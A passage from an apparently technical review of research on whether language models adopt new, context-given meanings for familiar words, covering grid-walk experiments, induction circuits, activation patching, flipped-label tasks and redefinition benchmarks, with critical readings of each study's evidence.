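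The points for any one day were widely scattered, typically lying 0.65 times the ring's radius from that day's centre, compared with 0.90 between adjacent days. But most of this scatter came from shifts that all seven days shared. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted the shared shift, the scatter fell to 0.23, and the days formed seven separate clusters. Different contexts moved the whole ring and sometimes changed its size, but largely kept the days in the same arrangement.

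They also varied the hour in sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}". 99.8 per cent of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekday ring, so the model normally adds information about the time of day in other directions, alongside the calendar order. But unlike the shuffled pairs, none of these texts contradicted the order of the week.

### Two new arrangements at once

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) arranged the same sixteen words in two new ways, on a grid and on a ring. They gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts that alternated between stretches of a walk on each. When the two walks were equally common, the averages at layer 26 showed both arrangements, in different principal components. The researchers describe these as orthogonal subspaces and argue that a model that only copied word pairs would have blended the two arrangements.

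The two shapes appeared in separate principal components, much as the two orders of the week did. This separation matters more than the right angle between the components, which is true of all principal components and so is not a finding in itself.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues also report a normalised energy for the ring, which rose from 0.785 with a short prompt to 0.828 after 1,400 tokens. Lower is better on this scale, where sixteen vectors on a perfect circle would score about 0.08 and sixteen random ones about 1.07. So although the plot shows a clear ring, most of the variation between the words has little to do with it. Familiar meanings could well account for some of that variation, though this measure can't show whether they do.

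This supports using the weekday result as a guide to the other words. The calendar order may have stayed visible because it forms a simple two-dimensional shape, which PCA finds easily. The familiar meanings of "apple" and "sand" have no such shape, so they could remain in the vectors without showing up in a plot.

### Other models and other graphs

Park and colleagues found similar results for the grid, ring and lattice in Llama-3.2-1B, the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, and two Gemma 2 models. In Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest of these, the ring appeared in the second and third components.

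In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Jack Ransome replicated the grid in Llama-3.1-8B, this time averaging over each word's last four appearances, and extended the result to other graph shapes. Ransome also compared the planes that held the grid across repeated runs. The planes were very similar when every word kept its position, but barely overlapped when the same words were placed at random in each run. So the directions Llama uses for grid positions seem to depend on which words are neighbours, rather than being fixed.

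*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* replicated the effect in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B. Besides normalised energy, it measured how closely the distance between two words' vectors correlated with the number of steps between the words on the graph. The fit generally improved with more context, but in OLMo, the vectors for sixteen words arranged in a line quickly came to reflect that line and then lost that structure later in the prompt. A role that a word gets from its use can therefore fade even while the prompt still supports it.

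### Straighter paths in some contexts

In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether other kinds of context change a model's vectors in the same way. They reproduced the grid pictures in Gemma 2 27B with 36 words. As the prompt grew, the picture at layer 2 stayed the same, but the grid emerged in the middle and late layers and was clearest at layer 44 of 46.

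Their main measure was how straight a path the vectors trace from one token to the next. At each token, they measured the angle between the previous step and the next one. An angle of 0 degrees means the path continues in a straight line, while unrelated random vectors would give about 120 degrees. They then calculated how much straighter the path was at a given layer than at the first layer. A straight path may help prediction, because the model can extend it to estimate the next vector.

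In natural text, paths were straightest in the middle layers, and shuffling the words reduced the effect. In grid walks, paths became straighter as the prompt grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens, and the scores for valid next words rose with straightness (r = 0.99). That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it is based on five averages that all increased with prompt length.

Prompts with worked examples gave a different result. In lists of question-and-answer pairs such as "Latvia" and "Riga", the path through the fixed formatting before each answer became straighter with more examples, but the path through the answers did not. In riddles, the path through the answer became less straight after eight examples. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models handle different kinds of context by different mechanisms. They did not intervene on the activations, so the straighter paths may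 not have affected the predictions. The measure also describes a sequence, not a word's meaning, and "Latvia" keeps its familiar meaning in these prompts. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that every prompt rearranges words as a grid walk does.

Hosseini and colleagues also tested whether Gemma was just copying. They showed it a five-word test walk once, early in a long prompt, and this made almost no difference to its predictions. But Gemma could still have been copying word pairs. A grid of 36 words has 60 edges, and the walk can cross each one in either direction. A prompt of about 1,000 words therefore already contains each ordered pair about eight times on average, so one more occurrence would hardly help.

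A second, more demanding experiment assigned four words from one category, such as animals or food, to each position on a four-by-four grid. Each visit to a position produced one of its four words at random. The prompt left out certain word pairs even though their positions were neighbours. Gemma still gave these pairs higher scores than pairs from positions that were not neighbours, though the advantage was smaller than for pairs that appeared in the prompt.

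Copying word pairs can't explain this by itself, but familiar meanings might. Suppose the position for animals is next to the one for food, and the prompt contains "dog bread" but never "cat bread". A model that knows cats are similar to dogs could use that to predict "bread" after "cat". The familiar meaning of "cat" would then be helping the model work out the word's new role, so the context could not have removed that meaning. Alternatively, Gemma might have learned from the prompt alone that "cat" and "dog" share neighbours. Repeating the experiment with four unrelated words at each position would show which explanation is right.

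## Does the model use the rearranged representations?

After a long enough walk, Llama's vectors for "apple", "bird" and the other words form a grid that matches their places in the prompt. Park and colleagues think Llama uses this grid to predict the next word, partly because the grid was in place shortly before the predictions began to improve quickly. Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that Llama predicts the next word by copying and that the grid is a by-product of the copying. If so, a word's new role can be visible in its vector without causing the model's answer.

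### How the copying works

An induction circuit is a set of attention heads that together predict that whatever followed a word earlier will follow it again. It combines two kinds of head in different layers. If the walk contains "apple bird" and, many words later, "apple" again, the circuit predicts "bird" next.

1. When the model reads "bird", a previous-token head attends to the position just before it. The head writes into the stream at "bird" that the preceding word was "apple".
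2. When the model reaches the second "apple", an induction head in a later layer looks for positions whose preceding word was "apple". Its query matches the key at "bird".
3. The induction head copies "bird" from that position to the current one, which raises the score for "bird" as the next word.

Consecutive words in a walk are always neighbours, so every word the circuit retrieves is a valid next step. If the prompt contains both "apple bird" and "apple house", the circuit can divide the probability between "bird" and "house" without any information about where "apple" is on the grid.

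### Removing the heads

To find these heads in Llama-3.1-8B, Arditi gave the model 32 random tokens followed by the same 32 tokens. In the second half, an induction head should attend to the token that followed the current token in the first half, and a previous-token head should attend one position back. Arditi ranked all 1,024 heads by how strongly they attended to those positions, then set the outputs of the top heads to zero while the model read grid walks of 1,400 words.

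| Heads set to zero | Accuracy | Grid in the PCA plot |
|---|---|---|
| none | about 0.90 | clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | not reported |
| top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | still visible |
| top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | disrupted |

Accuracy is again the total probability on valid next words. A model that spread its probability evenly over the sixteen words would score 0.19, because a word on this grid has three neighbours on average. Removing the top four induction heads lowered accuracy to about 0.60, and removing the top two previous-token heads lowered it slightly further. As the prompt grew, accuracy still rose without the induction heads but levelled off without the previous-token heads.

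These results are good evidence that Llama relies heavily on copying. They also show that the grid isn't enough for good predictions, since removing the induction heads halved accuracy but left the grid intact. But they don't show that the grid is unnecessary. Removing the previous-token heads destroyed both the grid and the predictions, so the predictions could have failed because Llama lost either the copying or the grid.

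In Arditi's circuit, previous-token heads record the preceding word at each position, and induction heads search these records to find earlier text. Llama therefore does use the information about neighbouring words that the grid is built from. Researchers still dispute whether it also uses the arrangement of all sixteen words as a map.

### How mixing neighbours produces a map

Previous-token heads could produce the grid without any map-making mechanism. At each occurrence of "bird", they add information about the preceding word, which is always one of its neighbours. Averaged over many occurrences, the vector for "bird" then contains "bird" plus a mixture of its neighbours. Arditi models this with one round of neighbour mixing,

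ẽᵢ = eᵢ + (1/nᵢ) Σ eⱼ

where eᵢ is the original vector for word i, nᵢ is the number of its neighbours, and the sum runs over those neighbours. Arditi applied the rule to sixteen random vectors of 4,096 numbers each. A PCA plot of the original vectors showed no pattern, while a plot of the mixed ones showed a clear grid.

It is easier to follow the arithmetic with four words on a line, A–B–C–D. Let their vectors be at right angles, with length 1. After mixing, they become:

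- A + B
- B + (A + C)/2
- C + (B + D)/2
- D + C

The difference between the first two is (A − C)/2, whose squared length is ¼ + ¼ = 0.5. The other pairs work the same way.

| Pair | Squared distance before | Squared distance after |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, C and D | 2 | 0.5 |
| B and C | 2 | 1 |
| A and C, B and D | 2 | 2.5 |
| A and D | 2 | 4 |

Before mixing, all the words are equally far apart. Afterwards, the distance between two words increases with the number of steps between them, even though each word received information only from its immediate neighbours.

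The mixed vector for A still contains all of A. If A stands for the familiar meaning of "apple", the rule has added the context meaning without removing the familiar one.

Llama's individual vectors show signs of this mixing. When "math" came after "plane" or "egg", its vector in the grid picture tended to lie between the average for "math" and the average for the preceding word.

Arditi acknowledges that the rule is a large simplification. A real attention head multiplies the preceding word's vector by a matrix that passes on only some of its directions, so a single head can't add an exact copy. The model also has many heads and layers that keep changing the result. A more serious problem is that neighbour mixing alone doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only after hundreds of words, since previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt.

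### Why the grid might appear late

Arditi points to a theory in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025). Yang and Tanaka also worked on the original grid experiment. The paper analyses a simplified transformer and takes its attention patterns as given. In each layer, a word attends to its own earlier occurrences, those of its neighbours, all the words together, and the first token of the prompt. Yang, Tanaka and Hu found that these four patterns account for more than 70 per cent of attention connections in real models.

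Yang and colleagues prove that the vectors for each word then settle towards a fixed vector as the prompt grows. Their upper bound on the remaining distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the position, so the bound is a quarter as large after 1,600 words as after 100. This could help explain the delay, because early in the prompt the vector for "apple" still depends on which words happened to come up, and that variation could hide the grid.

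The other part of the theory is that each layer averages a word with its neighbours again, which largely preserves patterns that change gradually across the graph and shrinks those that change sharply between neighbours. Suppose sixteen words form a ring, and each layer replaces a word's vector with half of itself plus half of its neighbours' average. A pattern that rises and falls once around the ring keeps 96 per cent of its size per layer. A pattern that repeats the values 1, 0, −1, 0 keeps only 50 per cent, because the neighbours' average is always 0. After five layers, the gradual pattern has 82 per cent of its original size and the other has 3 per cent.

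Yang and colleagues use this to explain how context suppresses familiar meanings. The words are placed randomly on the graph, so much of the difference between their familiar meanings is jagged, and they conclude that the layers effectively erase it. But their main analysis leaves out the residual stream, which keeps each word's embedding in the sum. If each layer in the example adds its average to the stream instead of replacing what is there, the gradual pattern grows about 29-fold over five layers and the jagged one about 8-fold. The jagged pattern becomes relatively less prominent but isn't removed. Yang and colleagues say their analysis can accommodate residual connections, but their main theorem concerns the ratio between the two kinds of pattern as the prompt length and number of layers approach infinity.

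The shuffled days of the week are a useful check on the claim of erasure. The new ring separated calendar neighbours, so the calendar order forms a jagged pattern on it, which the theory predicts should shrink. Yet the calendar order was still the most prominent arrangement at layer 21. The comparison isn't exact, because the prompt used random pairs and the theorem assumes a walk.

The theory also doesn't quite describe the heads that Arditi removed. It assumes that a head attending to a word's neighbours spreads its attention across all of them, roughly in proportion to how often they occur, but a previous-token head puts nearly all its attention on the neighbour that came just before. The theory explains how attention produces the grid, but not whether later layers respond to it.

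Yang and colleagues tested a prediction about behaviour by letting the walk jump to a random word 1 per cent of the time. They found that, with enough context, Llama's predictions stopped including these invalid steps. This fits a model that favours gradual patterns, but it also fits a copying circuit that favours the most frequent word pairs, since any particular random jump hardly ever recurs.

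### Two competing graphs

Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that Llama copies word pairs and also infers the structure behind them. Part of their case is that the grid and the ring appeared in separate principal components, whereas copying would have blended them.

Neighbour mixing can still leave the two arrangements separate. For example, seven words could have vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, with one ring linking each word to those one place away in a list and another linking it to those two places away. If walks on the two rings are equally common, mixing adds to each word the average of its four neighbours. PCA then shows the one-place ring as a perfect circle in the first two components, with 61 per cent of the variance, and the two-place ring as a perfect circle in the third and fourth, with 31 per cent. A pattern that changes gradually between neighbours on one graph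 usually changes sharply between neighbours on another, so PCA can separate the two arrangements even when a single simple rule produced both.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues also say that the internal geometry changes as the predictions improve. Their measure doesn't support this, since the ring's normalised energy rose slightly as the prompt grew, whereas a better fit would have lowered it. The stated uncertainty of the final figure, 0.076, is larger than the change, so the measurement shows no clear trend either way. The final score of 0.828 is also easy to reach, because sixteen vectors at right angles would score about the same if only a quarter of its neighbours' average were added to each.

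Their evidence from learning speed has a similar weakness. They fitted a model of changing belief to Llama's accuracy and found that Llama needed more context to learn the grid than the ring. They interpret this as a bias against complex structures, since the grid has 24 links and the ring has 16. But a model that copies word pairs after seeing them several times would also learn the ring sooner. A walk can cross each link in two directions, so a given ordered pair recurs about every 48 steps on the grid and every 32 on the ring. And when more of the prompt comes from the ring, there are fewer grid pairs to copy, which would delay learning of the grid under either explanation.

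### Transferring a preference between graphs

Kowalyshyn and colleagues also changed Llama's activations. They built 200 pairs of 1,400-token prompts, with one prompt in each pair a walk on the grid and the other a walk on the ring, both ending in the same word. They measured the average score of that word's neighbours on one graph minus the average score of its neighbours on the other. They then copied the last position's vector from one run, the clean run, into the run on the other graph. At layer 16, this moved the score difference 60 per cent of the way to its value in the clean run. The shift was 86 per cent at layer 26 and 99 per cent at layer 30 of 32.

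As with the ambiguous words, the near-complete transfer in late layers is weak evidence that the model uses the rearranged representations. The vector there largely determines the next prediction, so the patch would transfer that prediction just as well if a copying circuit had made it.

To address this, they looked separately at "held-out" links, which belong to the clean graph but did not appear in the corrupted prompt. At layer 30, the patch raised the scores of the words on those links too. But in the clean run, which supplied the patch, Llama had read a full walk on the clean graph. If that graph was the grid, each ordered pair of neighbours had appeared about 29 times on average. Llama could have copied the pairs in that run, and the patch could have carried the result into the corrupted run.

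A better test would leave the same links out of both prompts. Hosseini and colleagues came closer by leaving valid word pairs out of Gemma's prompts, so their result is stronger evidence that the model was not copying exact pairs.

In a steering experiment, Kowalyshyn and colleagues averaged Llama's last-position vectors over 1,000 grid-walk prompts and over 1,000 ring-walk prompts. They subtracted the ring average from the grid average and added five times the result to the last position in new ring prompts. This recovered 44.9% of the difference in scores between grid and ring prompts, compared with 1.9% for a random direction of the same length and −0.6% for a direction computed with shuffled labels. Subtracting the real direction moved the scores the other way.

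The controls show that the direction affects Llama's predictions, but not that it represents the structure of the grid, because the vectors after a grid walk also contain whatever the copying heads have written there. Steering was much less effective for individual held-out links, where an inferred structure should have helped most. So Llama may both copy and infer structure, as Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude, but most of their results would look similar if it only copied.

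### Removing the grid but keeping the heads

Ransome tested the grid more directly by removing it while leaving every attention head in place. Ransome ran the grid experiment ten times with the same word positions, combined the planes in which the grid appeared, and kept three directions that captured 93.3 per cent of the variation between them. Deleting these directions lowered accuracy from 89.4 to 69.5 per cent, whereas accuracy was 89.7 per cent when three random directions were deleted instead.

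The random control is weak because three random directions out of 4,096 contain, on average, less than 0.1 per cent of the variance. A fairer control would delete other directions along which the words vary just as much. Still, a fall of 20 points would be hard to explain if the model made no use of the grid.

It is easier to reconcile with Arditi's circuit than Ransome suggests. If the grid comes from records of the preceding word, deleting it should damage some of the records that the induction heads search. Ransome also deleted the directions after disabling 32 "copy heads", and accuracy fell further, from 28 to 20 per cent. Ransome takes this as a sign that the grid and the heads each contribute something of their own. But chance is 18.8 per cent, so there was little room for accuracy to fall, and the remaining heads may still have been doing some copying. (Ransome describes Arditi as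 tracing the geometry to induction heads, whereas it was the removal of previous-token heads that destroyed it.)

A model can correctly predict the next word in a walk either by copying from earlier in the walk or by using a map, so correct predictions don't show whether it uses the rearranged representations. A better test would use a question that the model can't answer by copying.

### Using the new role for another task

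Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) designed such tests in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They call a representation deployable in a given context if it causally affects the model's response to that context, and inert if it doesn't, even when a researcher can read it from the activations. A representation is flexibly deployable if the model can also use it in contexts other than the one that produced it. For example, the grid could be deployable when the model continues the walk but inert when the model is asked about the grid.

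They tested the chat versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and OLMo-2-13B from the Allen Institute for AI. They placed the words on lines and grids of 16 or 25 positions, with 1,000 random placements for each condition. In the "prefilled" version of their first test, the walk was the beginning of the model's own reply, so the model only had to continue it. In the "instruction" version, the walk was in the user's message and the model had to give the next word in a new reply, so a few formatting tokens came between the last word of the walk and the prediction.

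The models reliably gave a valid next word in the prefilled version but struggled in the instruction version, even though their vectors fitted the graph about equally well in both. A longer walk of 1,500 words didn't help. Having the right arrangement in the vectors for the walk was therefore not enough for the models to succeed in the instruction version.

Copying explains this gap well. An induction head looks for earlier occurrences of the current token. In the prefilled version, the current token is the last word of the walk, so the head can find what followed that word earlier. In the instruction version, the current token is part of the formatting, and the model first has to retrieve the last word. A model using a map would have the same problem if it hadn't identified its current position, so the result doesn't rule out a map, but it isn't evidence for one.

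In their other test, which they call adaptive world modelling, the prompt follows the walk with examples of a rule that maps each word to another, such as the word two places below it on the grid. The model then has to apply the rule to a new word. The two words linked by the rule never appear next to each other in a grid walk, so the model can't find the answer by recalling a single adjacent pair.

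All four open models did poorly. Their best results on grids were about 40 per cent, on the sixteen-word grid, for both one-step and two-step rules. Guessing comes close to that. For a one-step rule, picking a random neighbour of the new word is right 33.3 per cent of the time. For the two-step rule, the grid has only eight valid pairs, which together use each of the sixteen words once. The six pairs in the prompt and the word in the question use thirteen of them, so picking at random from the other three would also be right a third of the time.

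Lepori, Linzen and colleagues checked whether the models had failed because they didn't understand the rule. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, accuracy was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75 per cent on the grid of sixteen words. Those models could apply the rule when the prompt described the grid, but not when they had to infer the grid from a walk.

They also compared the vectors for the same words in the walk and in the examples of the rule, and found that the vectors from the examples reflected the grid less well. We would expect this from neighbour mixing, because a word in an example no longer follows one of its neighbours on the grid. The role a word acquired during the walk doesn't automatically carry over to its later occurrences.

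Timing could be another reason. The grid is clearest in fairly late layers, so the model's early layers can't use it when processing the words in the examples. Lepori and colleagues suggest that making these representations available to earlier layers might help, as back-patching did for "bank".

Their results show that the models use the grid poorly, but not that the grid is inert. They define inertness causally, and they did not intervene on the activations. A model might use the grid and still get the answer wrong at a later step. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports such a case, in which a model had an accurate map and used it, but behaved as if the map were incoherent. Low accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a representation has no effect.

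### Reasoning models

Models that reason in writing could get around the problem by reconstructing the grid in words. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 on adaptive world modelling, with walks of 1,500 tokens for grids and 1,500 pairs of neighbours for lines. Several did much better than the open models on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

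The two Gemini models scored at or near 100 per cent when the prompt described the grid, so they understood the rule. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they often recognised a grid of the right size, but an answer counted as correct even if it put every word in the wrong place. Telling the reasoning models the size of the grid, and that the rule mapped positions to positions, raised their scores, but not to 100 per cent. They evidently had trouble both reconstructing the grid and finding each word's place on it.

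Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did substantially better with its written reasoning switched off, but limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning generally lowered its performance. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues speculate that without written reasoning Flash had to rely on its internal representations, which may have been more accurate than its faulty attempts to describe the grid.

### Solved examples from other grids

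More recent models can do better when the prompt gives complete solved examples before the question. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. Each example had its own walk of 48 to 80 words, several word pairs that illustrated the two-step rule, and the correct answers. The words were in different places in each grid, so the model couldn't copy an answer from an earlier one.

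Accuracy rose with the number of solved examples in nine models from seven families, including the open Qwen3, Llama 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families. With 32 solved examples, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra scored more than 80 per cent, even with written reasoning turned off. Examples on graphs of a different shape also helped. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues had tried solved examples without success, but they used only three, each with three pairs to illustrate the rule.

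Part of the improvement comes from better guessing. Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the words of the last walk, which destroyed most of the information about the grid. The Qwen3 models did almost as well as before. They had apparently learned from the solved examples to choose among the words that had not appeared in the word pairs. Shuffling hurt GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus considerably more, so these models must have used the walk.

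Matsutani and colleagues also counted only the answers that fell among the three remaining words. Guessing would make a third of these correct. With solved examples, the models scored above that, some by a wide margin. The researchers conclude that elimination explains a large part of the gains, but not all.

They looked inside the three Qwen3 models to find out what had changed. A linear probe could identify which words were neighbours on the grid about equally well with or without solved examples, and the normalised energy barely changed, so the models' map of the grid was no better. But a probe trained on prompts with solved examples failed to recover the grid from prompts without them, which suggests that the models encoded the map along different directions in the vectors when given solved examples.

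Matsutani and colleagues also report that the average vector shifted at nearly a right angle to the directions that encode the grid. This is less informative, because a random shift in a 2,560-dimensional space would typically make an angle of about 88 degrees with any given plane. Two other changes bear more directly on whether the model uses the grid. The words in the rule's examples came to reflect the grid better, and in the middle and later layers the last position attended relatively more to the walk.

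To test whether the models used the map, the researchers deleted the probe's directions from the vectors for the words in the last walk. They did this at every layer, retrained the probe and repeated for twenty rounds. As a control, they removed components of the same size in random directions, a fairer comparison than Ransome's. Deleting the map lowered the probability of the correct answer more than the control did, and this difference was larger when the prompt contained solved examples.

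This is the best evidence so far that a model can use an inferred map for a new task. Matsutani and colleagues describe the use as greater but still partial, and acknowledge that their control doesn't cover other information relevant to the task. For example, the deleted directions might also hold records of preceding words, which a model could use to work out two steps without a map. All the words in these prompts are also names of fruit, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could use a new role that conflicts with a word's normal meaning.

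## Does a stated redefinition displace the familiar meaning?

The grid experiments required models to infer a word's new role, and many models failed to do so. A stated definition, such as "in this game, doctor means forest", removes the need to infer it and can contradict the familiar meaning outright. It therefore tests more directly whether the new meaning displaces the familiar one.

### Flipped labels

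Early work studied this question with classification tasks. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) showed models examples with reversed labels, so that favourable reviews were labelled "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive". The models then labelled new reviews, and the researchers scored their answers against the ordinary labels. A model that followed the examples would therefore score well below 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing.

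When given 16 examples per label with the labels swapped, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent average accuracy across six tasks, measured against the original labels. Reversing every answer would have lowered its accuracy to 9.7 per cent, so it reversed roughly five answers in six. Smaller models barely changed their answers, and even the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell only to about the level of guessing. Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override a label's usual meaning emerges as models get larger.

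Instruction tuning, which is further training on following written instructions, made it harder for models to adopt reversed labels. When every label was reversed, Google's PaLM models scored as low as 31 per cent against the original labels, but the tuned versions never did worse than guessing. Tuning did help models use arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", which had no relevant meaning to overcome.

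Open models also have trouble with reversed labels. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with ordinary ones. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, concludes that models with 1 to 12 billion parameters cannot flip their labels at all. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero. But this rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which no answer can do, so it is zero by definition.

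Krishna Kumar's other figures show a partial reversal. On one set of reviews, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 90.4 per cent of the time without examples. After eight examples with reversed labels, it gave the true label 47.4 per cent of the time and the reversed one 52.6 per cent. A single reversed example had lowered accuracy by only 5 to 10 points on such tasks, so the effect was still growing, and eight examples may be too few for a full reversal.

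Even a complete reversal wouldn't show that "negative" had come to mean "favourable" to the model. The model could use "negative" as an arbitrary code for good reviews and still read the word normally everywhere else.

### When larger models did worse

Other early tests stated the new meaning outright. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a report on a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, includes a set of 1,244 questions called Redefine. One prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, with 4 and 3 as the possible answers. People agreed with the intended answers on every question they checked. But in every series of models, the largest did worse than the smallest, and in over half of the series the largest did no better than guessing. *Inverse Scaling* suggests that what larger models learned in training is harder to override.

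*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) reports a similar result for code. The prompts swapped the names of two built-in Python functions, "len" and "print". Large models still preferred the usual code, which was now wrong, to the unusual code that the swap required.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance on six of the contest's eleven tasks fell as models grew, but began to improve again once they were large enough. Adding one worked example to the prompt removed the downward trend on all eleven.

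In *Pitfalls of Scale* (2025), Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues found signs of the older pattern in more recent models. They gave 18 models new values for physical and mathematical constants and new sizes for units of measurement. The hardest condition redefined one constant as another of a very different size, such as π as Planck's constant, and asked questions that took several steps. In free-form answers, Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters gave the original answer, the one that was correct before the redefinition, 20, 33 and 53 per cent of the time. When the original answer was listed as an option, the largest model chose it 93 per cent of the time.

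There were only 15 constants, so the free-form percentages represent 3, 5 and 8 answers. A model can also fall back on the original answer only if it could give that answer in the first place, and before the redefinition the three models had answered 8, 12 and 11 of the questions correctly. Dividing by those numbers gives 38, 42 and 73 per cent, which leaves almost no difference between the two smaller models. The questions also allow another explanation for the original answers. One question is about the Earth's surface area, which a model might recall without using π, and which stays the same however π is redefined. On the simplest questions, such as the first digit of a constant with an absurd new value, the same three models each gave the original answer to at most one of the 15.

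### What newer models do

The strongest current models almost always follow the stated meaning in the Redefine questions. Wu and Xiao (2026) reran all 1,244 questions in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed the stated meaning 99.8 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 95.0 per cent, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so only 63.0 per cent of the time. Without the redefinition, both OpenAI models gave the usual answer about 98 per cent of the time. Most of the models in the original contest had no instruction tuning, so the newer models differ from them in more than size.

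Wu and Xiao also wrote questions about an invented trading desk and an invented restaurant group, then withheld the definitions. GPT-6 Astra was wrong on 36.5 per cent of the questions about redefined common words, compared with 12.7 per cent for invented words and 4.2 per cent for words in their usual sense. For an older DeepSeek model, supplying the definition raised accuracy on such questions from 70 to 97 per cent. An explanation the model wrote from its own knowledge of the term raised accuracy only to 71 per cent. In real contracts, though, supplying the definition fixed only about half the errors.

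Translation gives a different kind of evidence because the redefined word appears in a whole sentence. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) assigned new English meanings to 150 familiar Mandarin nouns. For example, they might tell the model that the word for "programmer" means "apple" and then ask it to translate a sentence about ripeness or employment.

Nine models used the new meaning in 75 per cent of their translations, the familiar one in 19 per cent and both in under 1 per cent. They used the new meaning 86 per cent of the time when the sentence suited it, and 64 per cent of the time even when the sentence suited the familiar meaning. They used it slightly less often for the most frequent nouns (71 per cent) than for the least frequent (79 per cent).

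In each of the four open model families, the larger model used the new meaning more often than the smaller one. The rates ranged from 25 per cent for DeepSeek-LLM-7B to 98 per cent for Gemma-3-27B.

Models could also follow a definition too readily. When instructed to ignore any new rule and then given the definition, they still used the new meaning 60 per cent of the time. Replacing "means" with "may mean" lowered the overall rate from 75 to 57 per cent.

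These translations count as behavioural override, but a model can produce some of them by copying. The prompt contains the English word "apple" next to the Mandarin word, so the model can insert "apple" in the right place without processing the Mandarin word as the name of a fruit.

*When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) found that models sometimes disregarded a stated definition altogether in formal logic problems. The study gave 30 short trick questions to Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. One question redefined AB, normally "A and B", to mean A + B ("A or B"), and asked the models to simplify AB + A′B, where A′ means "not A". If the redefinition applies to both products, the expression becomes A + B + A′ + B, which is always true. ChatGPT and Gemini applied the ordinary rules and answered B. Another question described a NAND gate, a standard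 circuit component, as giving 1 only when both inputs are 1. Claude rejected this description and used the gate's standard behaviour.

Claude and ChatGPT each scored 85.7 per cent on the questions that redefined something, and Gemini scored 71.4 per cent. Those figures match a set of seven questions on which Claude and ChatGPT made one error each and Gemini made two. The errors show that capable models sometimes revert to a standard meaning in very simple problems. Thota and colleagues call the failures systematic, but four errors are too few to establish how common they are.

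An error after a redefinition might come from general difficulty with unfamiliar rules rather than from the familiar meaning. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) separates these two causes. One version of its test swaps the meanings of familiar programming operators. Another gives the operators' normal meanings to characters from Caucasian Albanian, a rare ancient script, so the model has to follow a stated rule but no familiar meaning conflicts with it.

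### Measuring interference

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, applied a similar control to ordinary words and measured probabilities instead of counting errors. Measuring probabilities can show that the familiar meaning has made a wrong answer more likely, even when the model answers correctly. Wang compares the method to the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour.

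In one of Wang's prompts, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model must complete the phrase "a word related to 'doctor' is". The target is "forest", which fits the new meaning, and the distractor is "hospital", which fits the familiar one. The neutral control replaces "doctor" in both places with a word that has only weak associations here, such as "class". Both prompts contain "forest" and neither contains "hospital", so a tendency to repeat words from the prompt should affect both alike.

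For each prompt x, Wang calculated the margin

S(x) = log P(target) − log P(distractor)

using natural logarithms. The interference Δ is the average margin with neutral words minus the margin with the familiar word:

Δ = mean S(neutral) − S(conflict)

Gemma-2-2B-Instruct had a margin of 8.03 for "doctor" and an average margin of 16.64 for six neutral words, so the interference was 8.61. The new meaning was still strongly favored, since a margin of 8.03 makes "forest" about 3,000 times as likely as "hospital". At the neutral-word average, the ratio would be about 17 million. A test that recorded only the preferred answer would have missed this difference.

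The large margin for "forest" is weak evidence on its own that the model reads "doctor" as meaning forest. If it did, "tree" would be at least as natural an answer as "forest", which only repeats the definition. The interference is more informative, because repetition can help the model in both prompts.

### The strength of the familiar meaning

Wang tested 11 open models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Each of the 176 items was worded four ways, as a game rule, a glossary entry, a technical convention and a definition for one passage only. Average interference was positive in every model, ranging from 1.31 to 2.71, and under every wording, ranging from 1.75 for technical conventions to 3.15 for game rules.

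The table lists the four kinds of redefinition. The last column shows how much interference increases for each extra unit of the model's ordinary preference for the distractor. Wang measured that preference without any definition, using prompts such as "a word related to doctor is".

| Kind | Example (distractor) | Items | Interference | Effect of prior preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | "small" means big (tiny) | 80 | 1.16 | 0.026 |
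| Arbitrary | "doctor" means forest (hospital) | 36 | 3.97 | 0.202 |
| Another sense or entity | "jaguar" means car (animal) | 30 | 2.66 | 0.150 |
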